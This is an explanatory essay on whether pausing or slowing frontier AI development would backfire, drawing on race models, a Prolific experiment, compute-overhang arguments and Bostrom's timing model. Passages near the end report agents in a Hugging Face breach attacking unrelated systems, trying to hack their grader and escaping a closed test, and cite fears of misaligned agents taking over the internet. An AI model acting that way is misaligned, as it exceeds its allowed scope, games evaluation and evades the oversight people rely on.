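In the first row, the slowdown backfires. It would not if the rival's chance of being first stayed below 40%, so even in this case the argument holds only if the slowdown uses up most of the lead.

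If a country has a large lead, slowing down is probably worth the risk as long as the slowdown ends before rivals catch up. If Trump were right that the United States is up to two years ahead, it could pause for six months and still be up to eighteen months ahead, so his estimate is a better argument for slowing down than against it. If the lead is four months, a six-month pause would be much harder to defend without some way of slowing China too.

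When both sides are equally careful, the slowdown can't backfire in this way. Even if the rival is certain to build first, the risk stays at 15%. Someone might still oppose the slowdown because they dislike the idea of Chinese dominance, but that objection is about power rather than safety. Differences in care between American and Chinese developers are hard to measure, so nobody should be confident that the gap is as wide as the 10 points in the first row.

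If a rival depends on the frontrunner's technology, a slowdown by the frontrunner also slows the rival, which therefore gains less ground. Chinese companies partly depend on the United States because they distill American models and rent American chips, though they could probably keep improving without either. The United States is now trying to cut off both. If it succeeds, Chinese developers will fall further behind for a while, so the United States would lose relatively little of its lead by slowing down now. But the restrictions will also push Chinese developers to manage without American technology, and once they have learned to do so, a slowdown will reduce the American lead by more.

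## What race models and experiments say about slowing down

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a more rigorous way to study whether a rival would follow a slowdown or exploit it. It also helps separate a country's own interest from the risk of catastrophe, since a country that slows down alone may lose the race but still make the world safer.

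### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who think an agreement to slow down is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, a player wants to race only if the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will turn up goes after a rabbit alone.

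As in Grace's game of building or holding back, which of the two describes AI depends on how dangerous AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple model of this. If both sides build superintelligence, each has an even chance of getting there first. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and disaster costs 90. One side can then expect the following:

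| 5% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

| 20% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does. At 20% it is a trust game. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect to lose 10, so it would rather hold back too, but it will still build if it expects its rival to. The game changes from one type to the other when the chance of disaster equals W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. Here that is 10%. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%.

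The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that fear of disaster can't deter anyone from building unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". By this formula, that is true only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as disaster would be bad. Some people might, since, as one reader of the post pointed out, a leader may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

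Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game matters most for treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on an agreement to hold back, so the agreement needs inspectors and heavy penalties. In a trust game, neither side wants to cheat, so each only needs assurance that the other will comply, though that is still hard to get. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks any arms control would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily, and a country that fears a breakout will race in either game.

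In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the trust game from the racers' own beliefs. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it risks war between great powers, as well as losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer that everyone stop.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research institute RAND, derives a similar dividing line. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival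 therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a trust game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, the dividing line is c = 2.

As in Grace's game, a second reckless project adds no danger, so c makes no difference to a country whose rival is already accelerating. Abraham and colleagues mention relaxing this assumption in future work.

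They also consider a longer race, in which each round may bring AGI and otherwise brings ordinary profits from better AI. Caution is easier to sustain if it is also more profitable in the meantime, but it probably isn't, since customers pay for the best model they can get. If caution is less profitable, their formula implies that restraint is hardest while AGI seems distant, because there are many profitable rounds to give up, and becomes easier as AGI approaches. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the American and Chinese race as a series of games and likewise concludes that accumulating existential risk could make cooperation possible.

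Neither the LessWrong model nor RAND's can show that a one-sided slowdown would backfire. In both, one careless builder is enough to create the full risk of catastrophe, so a country that slows down alone changes who wins the race but not the risk. A model could test for backfire only if the risk depended on who wins and how carefully the winner builds.

### How close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones start from. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also feel some degree of enmity towards each other, and at the maximum, a team considers a rival's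 safe success as bad as a disaster.

The three were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

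With one rival, a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability doesn't cut corners on safety, because it can't tell whether doing so would change the result. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead accepts 70%.

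This suggests that a slowdown could backfire even if the laggard never wins. A leader that slows down to make its system safer is using its lead for precautions, as the leader in the model already does. But a law might delay the leader without making its system any safer, for instance by holding up its data centres. If that cut its lead from 0.6 to 0.3, it would enter the final stretch with half as much lead to use for precautions.

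Limits on computing power are a related case. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Taking resources away must therefore delay AGI but raise the risk in some markets. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both the total speed and the danger, which agrees with the five-team column above.

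Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a country's odds, so everyone stays fairly careful. Public information then makes the race safer than secrecy does, because a country that sees it is far behind competes less. Public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's plotted example, which assumes strong enmity, this switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead half as large as the performance given up for full safety brings a 95% chance of winning.

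So the 2013 finding isn't a general argument against the transparency laws that many advocates want. Those laws mostly cover safety plans and accidents anyway, and independent testers already publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The Americans couldn't see the real number, feared that they were behind and built as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower revived a satellite programme that he had given low priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and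 provoked no race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and have accepted a treaty that gives them peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. All four cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

The history of the atomic bomb bears on when to slow down. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the path was clear enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness. If AI follows the same course, rivals will find it harder to hold back as the path to superintelligence becomes clearer, which counts against the plan to keep the lead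 now and slow down at the end. RAND's longer game suggests that holding back gets easier near the end, because the profits from racing matter less then. The models don't show which effect is stronger.

A laggard's response also depends on how hostile it is. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a slowdown that lets it catch up could lead it to use the technology. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work. In that case, a slowdown that narrows the gap might make the laggard more cautious.

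### When only the frontrunner pauses

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the choice between racing and pausing at the centre of their model. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause, and five numbers describe their situation:

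| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far ahead the frontrunner is | 0.2 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: how easily luck overcomes a lead | 0.2 |
| W | Winner's advantage: 0 if the loser does just as well, 1 if the winner takes all | 1 |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | 1 |
| s | Safety of a state that races (a state that pauses has a safety of 1) | 0.85 |

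A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states do the same thing, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Here Δ/σ is 1, so the frontrunner wins 73% of the time and the laggard 27%. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost,

B = (1 − s)/σ,

which comes to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. If the frontrunner alone pauses, its chance of winning falls to

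Q = P/(P + (1 − P)e^B).

That is 0.731/(0.731 + 0.269 × 2.117), or 56%. The laggard's chance rises from 27% to 44%.

Each state then compares what it can expect from racing and from pausing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both. Four outcomes are possible:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
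- Trust: each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Which one occurs depends mainly on C. With the other values as above, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the boundaries here:

| Outcome | C if the two are level | C if the frontrunner leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Trust | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never |
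| Subversion | Never | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

At C = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the result is Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.50 from pausing and 0.47 from racing, since it will probably win either way and would rather not risk a catastrophe. The laggard's is 0.31 from racing and 0.27 from pausing, because it has less to lose and the frontrunner's caution gives it a chance to get ahead.

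Opponents of a unilateral slowdown predict Subversion. With a slightly smaller prize (W = 0.7 instead of 1), it disappears because the laggard also prefers to pause. It also disappears if the laggard thinks a catastrophe is more than 1.57 times as bad as winning is good, and human extinction should easily be that bad. But each state acts on its own estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. A frontrunner that puts this at 10 will pause, while a laggard that puts it at 1 will race. If advocates persuade only the frontrunner's government, Subversion is likely.

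Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the cost as higher. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. We can infer little from it about governments in late 2026, when President Trump was promising not to slow AI development.

Although the laggard's opportunism reduces the frontrunner's chance of winning, Subversion still cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than half. If both states race, either winner has a safety of 0.85, so the risk is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses, a catastrophe can happen only if the laggard wins, so the risk is the laggard's 44% chance of winning times 15%, or 6.6%.

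That reassuring result comes from assuming that both racers are equally risky and that a pausing state can't cause a catastrophe. The model's "pause" is also closer to developing with every precaution than to stopping, since a frontrunner that pauses alone still builds superintelligence first 56% of the time.

### If the laggard is less careful

The usual fear about slowing down is that the rival is more reckless. Roussel and colleagues leave this out by giving both racers the same risk. The following extension is this reference's own calculation. Let f be the chance of catastrophe if a racing frontrunner wins, and l the chance if a racing laggard wins. The boost B stays fixed, and a pausing player still carries no risk.

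If both race, the risk is Pf + (1 − P)l. If the frontrunner pauses, it is (1 − Q)l. The pause backfires if it makes the total larger, which happens when

l/f > P/(P − Q).

With the values above, a pause by the frontrunner increases the overall risk only if the laggard is more than 4.3 times as risky as the frontrunner would be if it raced. If the two start level, the threshold is 2.8 times. A frontrunner with a longer lead loses less of its chance of winning by pausing, so it can pause against a more reckless rival without increasing the overall risk. The racing frontrunner's risk is 15% throughout the table.

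| Chance of catastrophe if the laggard wins | Risk if both race | Risk if the frontrunner pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 19% | 13% |
| 65% | 28% | 28% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% |

Because a laggard's risk can't exceed 100%, no laggard can be 4.3 times as dangerous as a racing frontrunner whose risk is above 23%. In that case, pausing can't backfire in this version of the model. So someone who thinks the leading companies are more dangerous has less reason to worry about who would overtake them.

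Other assumptions would change the threshold, and most would lower it. It falls to 3.2 if the pausing frontrunner still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. It falls further, to about 2.6, if taking more risk also makes the laggard faster. Holding B fixed excludes this effect, but in the original model any safety a state gives up adds to its speed, so a laggard that takes four times the risk should also gain more ground.

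If the frontrunner halts completely for so long that it is certain to lose, Q is zero and the threshold falls to 1, its lowest value. The halt then backfires against any rival that is even slightly less careful than the frontrunner would have been. A halt that cut the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90% to 40%, as in the earlier example of a small lead, would put the threshold at 1.8. People who disagree about whether a slowdown would backfire may therefore agree about how careful the rival is but have different slowdowns in mind.

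Letting the race continue after somebody wins would favour the pause. The model ends at the first win, but a careless laggard that comes second could still lose control of its AI. If the winner can't prevent that, the laggard's danger exists whether or not the frontrunner pauses, so pausing only removes the frontrunner's own danger. Roussel and colleagues list a race that continues after the first success among the extensions they would like to see.

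Nobody has measured how the chances of losing control compare between any two real developers, so there is no real ratio to put into the formula.

### An experiment with people

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. About 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and their average age was 28. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

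The participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The round also paid a small amount:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

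The large prize made a small advantage very valuable. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright at a 10% risk and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again and can each expect about 7. Emery-Xu and colleagues would call this a highly decisive race.

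Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their taste for gambling, which the researchers had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

Players seemed to copy each other, a pattern found by looking through the data afterwards. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

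The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each additional step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that didn't. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the association was weak and in the opposite direction.

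If laggards do take more risks the further behind they are, a frontrunner that slowed down might make its rival more careful by letting it come closer. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a closer race to be more dangerous, because the leader starts cutting corners. Both could be true, with the leader taking more risks and the laggard fewer, but an effect this fragile is a poor basis for predicting what China or the United States would do.

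The finding that participants copied each other is better supported, and it bears on the argument that a rival would exploit a slowdown. Many participants responded to caution by being cautious themselves, although the rules rewarded them for taking advantage of it. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even this is only an association, since each choice also reflected everything that had happened earlier in the race.

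States differ from these players in ways that could push the result in either direction. A government has advisers, elections, years to think and far more at stake than £2, and it can talk to its rival, which the participants could not do. The experiment tells us even less about catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas losing control of AI would hurt everyone. A player who feared a setback therefore had no reason to care whether the rival was careful. Players also could not pause, because even the Safe choice moved them forward. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown to later versions, which would bring the game closer to the choice governments face.

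## Would a pause be followed by faster, riskier progress?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe worry most about what happens when a pause is lifted. Even if every country paused together, progress might resume with a jump too large for anyone to manage. Much of the argument dates from the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023), a collection of essays on whether slowing AI would help. In the essay that drew the most comments, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a moratorium would make catastrophe more likely.

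### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is computing power or know-how that accumulates unused during a pause. Suppose a worldwide rule bans training any model more capable than today's. Chipmakers keep selling better chips, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each one. When the rule ends, developers can use all of this in a single training run. Their first system is then far more capable than the last one before the pause, and nobody has been able to study the systems that would have come in between.

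If the computing power available for training grows 2.5-fold a year, the first training run after a two-year pause could be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large as the last one before it. After a six-month pause, it could be about 1.6 times as large. This growth rate is realistic, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But many of those chips run existing models for customers, so the largest training runs may grow at a different rate.

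A pause would probably slow this growth, because a company that can't train a bigger model has less reason to buy chips. Belrose notes that the performance a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If developers' budgets froze and only prices improved, the first run after two years would be just 1.7 times as large. Better methods push the figure up. Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the debate, cites an estimate for computer vision in which the computing needed for a given result halved every nine months. That is also a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, though a very uncertain one. Multiplying the two effects gives the effective size of the first run, compared with the last one before the pause:

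| During a two-year pause | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Effective size of the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets freeze, methods stand still | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Chips grow as now, methods stand still | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Budgets freeze, methods improve | 1.7 | 6.25 | 11 |
| Chips grow as now, methods improve | 6.25 | 6.25 | 39 |

Even the last row doesn't put AI ahead of where it would have been without a pause, since the same chips and methods would have produced a series of models over those two years. The danger is that a pause would skip the earlier models in that series. Belrose herself expects gradual progress by default because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in capability, but that also makes the jump after a pause smaller.

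Regulators could also lift the pause in stages. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful schedule, and points out that the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than if there had been no pause. It would, but how much faster depends on the schedule. If regulators released the two-year backlog over the following two years, training runs would grow 6.25-fold a year. If they released it over four years, training runs would grow about fourfold a year. AI chip sales grew at close to the higher rate in 2023, so that pace would be fast but not unprecedented.

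Whether faster, riskier progress would follow a pause depends largely on what the pause covers. Belrose assumed that it would leave chips alone, because they have too many other uses to restrict easily. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who had long directed grants to AI safety, described an ideal global pause that would also stop the building of the hardware most useful for large training runs, though he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit computing power directly and so should leave less of an overhang than a ban on training.

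A ban on training alone might be followed by a bigger jump in progress now than it would have been in 2023, because companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already have. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Better methods could also accumulate faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If a pause stopped large training runs but existing models kept doing AI research, the gain from methods could exceed the 2.5-fold a year in the table.

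Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That kind of slowdown would hide the overhang. The public would lose the chance to adapt to each new model, and a loss of control could still begin inside a company.

### Looking for overhangs elsewhere

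In AI Impacts' 2023 study *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched for precedents in which a technology progressed steadily, was halted by something outside the technology, and then grew rapidly because its inputs had kept improving in the meantime. He looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies.

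The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, which became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast gains followed, though they didn't quite reach the old trend. Progress in optical cables halted and caught up more clearly, but it halted for a technical reason, because the next generation needed three changes at once. Heninger found no cost data that could settle the case of alcohol after Prohibition. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

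AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Investors and talented people leave a field that governments have stopped, and the talented people take longer to return. A pause may also reduce demand for advanced chips, because AI developers are among the main buyers. By contrast, the halt in car speed records had no effect on jet engine design, because makers of record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines.

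This evidence makes a severe overhang less likely, though by less than a reader might expect from several hundred graphs. Only graphs that include a halt imposed from outside could have shown such an overhang, and Heninger doesn't say how many do. The point about demand also applies less to a ban on training that lets companies keep selling access to their existing models, since those sales would keep money and engineers in the industry.

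### Does safety research need better models?

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage safety research. Researchers make progress by observing how a model misbehaves, trying a correction and seeing whether it works. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and relied heavily on theory, with what she considered poor results. A sudden jump in capabilities after the pause would give researchers less time to correct mistakes, and she thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from such jumps.

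The precedent is weaker than it looks because researchers during a pause would still have modern language models, and researchers before 2020 had nothing like them. Commenters on the essay argued that future AI might be dangerous for reasons that don't show up in current systems, and that building more powerful systems to find out could itself be the dangerous step. Belrose replied that anyone who expects such a danger needs a reason to think people couldn't deal with it as it arose. One participant asked whether acting on an untestable claim would mean pausing indefinitely.

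Belrose's optimism about alignment matters to her conclusion, because if models are easy to align, a pause has smaller benefits and its side effects become relatively more important. But as one commenter noticed, the side effects would be smaller too, since a few years of worse safety research would do less harm. Belrose also conceded that slowing AI in general was a more reasonable position than a moratorium, and that overhang would be less acute in a slowdown.

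By 2026, her claim about feedback had become an argument for slowing down. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to deceive people significantly or to act coherently in the world. He writes that studying them for alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

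The breach at Hugging Face supports the first part of this. OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Researchers no longer have to wait for a stronger model to study such behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would spend the time on alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Safety research still depends on capable models, but the existing ones will probably give researchers enough to study for some time. Nobody has measured how long, and "a year or two" is Amodei's judgement.

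Amodei also has an interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. But his proposal would also burden the company by requiring it to take longer over its models and let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe.

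In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit answers Belrose's objections better than a moratorium does because researchers keep getting feedback from new models. Unused computing power also can't all go into one enormous training run as long as the limit stays in force.

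### A pause that never ends

Barnett feared that nobody would ever lift a pause. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

Some moratoriums have ended quickly, and others have become permanent. Biologists suspended research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under guidelines the next year. But the 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, after the accident at Fukushima, was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause would also become permanent if developers had to prove their systems safe, because no known test could rule out an AI that hides its intentions. The overhang would make this more likely, because the longer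 a pause lasted, the bigger the jump politicians would fear on lifting it, and the more reason they would have to extend it.

He also doubted that a ban could last for decades without a global police state. He thought developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with an amount of computing that cost about $1 million in 2023, and that the price of computing halves every two or three years. Even if governments made chips far more expensive, cheaper production might cancel the increase within a decade. Enforcing the ban would then require watching many people and suppressing the publication of new methods.

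A ban might raise the risk of an AI catastrophe if it holds for years and then fails, but not if it works and never ends. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, beyond governments' control. The overhang would then be at its largest, and nobody could release it gradually.

The concerns about overhang and permanence therefore partly exclude each other. A short pause leaves little unused computing power, and if a pause is permanent, developers never get to use what has built up. The danger comes from a long pause that ends suddenly, and whether that happens depends on who decides to end it and on what grounds.

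In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim supported an eventual moratorium on dangerous models but thought a temporary pause was neither necessary for building the institutions to govern AI nor sufficient to reduce the risk. He argued that no one could monitor a pause and that companies might carry on as before while delaying their releases slightly. He wanted countries to begin by registering large models and giving regulators clear legal powers. He also wanted them to pass laws at once that would ban training systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. Each kind of dangerous model would stay banned until safety experts agreed it was safe enough to allow.

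Such a body would address much of what worries Belrose and Barnett, because it could relax the rules for one kind of system at a time instead of having to either end the pause entirely or extend it again. Barnett's problem of proof would remain, since the experts might never agree. The body was also not close to existing in late 2026, when the United States and China were still working out how to tell each other about incidents.

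### When a pause buys the most safety

Bostrom's timing model gives another reason to doubt early pauses. In its simplest version, people now alive have a yearly chance of dying of m₀ = 1/40 until superintelligence arrives, and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards if all goes well. The chance that it kills everyone starts at *p* and declines at a continuous rate *r* as safety work advances. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

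t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take a starting risk of 20%:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

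In a later version of the model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study its weaker predecessors, and Bostrom assumes that they make moderate progress. Once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, researchers can test it in confinement and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid gains for some weeks or months, which he calls a "safety windfall", then fast progress for about another year, and then a decline as the easier problems run out. Under most of his assumptions, the best pause starts when the system is ready and lasts for months or a few years. Speeding up beforehand is often worthwhile because it brings the windfall sooner. In one scenario, AGI would take five years by default, and the best plan is to launch it 1.3 years from the start.

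These results count only the interests of people now alive, which greatly affects how long the pause should be. In the model, waiting always lowers the risk of catastrophe. The model limits the delay because people die while they wait and value distant years less. Someone who wanted only to minimise the risk would wait far longer, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. So the model can't show that an early pause backfires, only that it adds less safety per month than a late one.

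Regardless of whose interests count, that comparison of early and late months depends on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and does not measure. Amodei's experience with current models gives it some support. The Hugging Face breach, in which models escaped from a closed test, is a reason not to rely on it, because building the dangerous system first and studying it afterwards requires a test environment that can contain it. A late pause also requires developers to recognise when to pause. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, so anyone waiting for an unmistakable signal may have little time to act on it.

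Safety tests can help developers decide when to launch. Bostrom adds a version in which riskier systems are more likely to fail each test, and the developer launches or waits depending on the results. This works better than fixing any launch date in advance, provided that the people in charge delay the launch when a test fails.

### Who stops, and for how long

Of the pauses Bostrom compares, the one in which a frontrunner uses its lead to pause has the smallest overhang, because it ends when a competitor catches up. With a lead of four to ten months and computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, the next training run would be 1.4 to 2.1 times as large. This pause can also come when the windfall is available. It may be too short, although a competitor might agree to stop as well if the evidence of danger were clear enough.

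Scott Alexander (2023) noted in *Pause For Thought* that some leading labs had promised to use their lead this way, "with varying levels of believability". OpenAI tried this on a small scale in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, it paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned run was reportedly on hold in September while it put new safeguards in place. Computing power grows by about 4% in two weeks, so the first pause created a negligible overhang, but it may also have added little safety.

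A government's moratorium can last longer, which allows a larger overhang and makes an orderly end harder. Bostrom thinks a rule permitting AGI once it meets safety standards would be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could write the standards precisely enough. An international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development would not continue in any country. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

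In 2026, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had tied his plan to keeping advanced chips away from China, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to object.

### Pausing too early

An early pause could raise the risk if it made a later, more useful one less likely. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a well-timed pause would cut it to 12% but has only a 50% chance of happening. The expected risk is 16%. Now suppose an early pause lowers the risk by two percentage points, whether or not the later pause happens, but leaves people less willing to stop again. The early pause raises the expected risk if it reduces the chance of the later one from 50% to below 25%. If it instead set a precedent and raised that chance to 60%, the expected risk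 would fall to about 13%.

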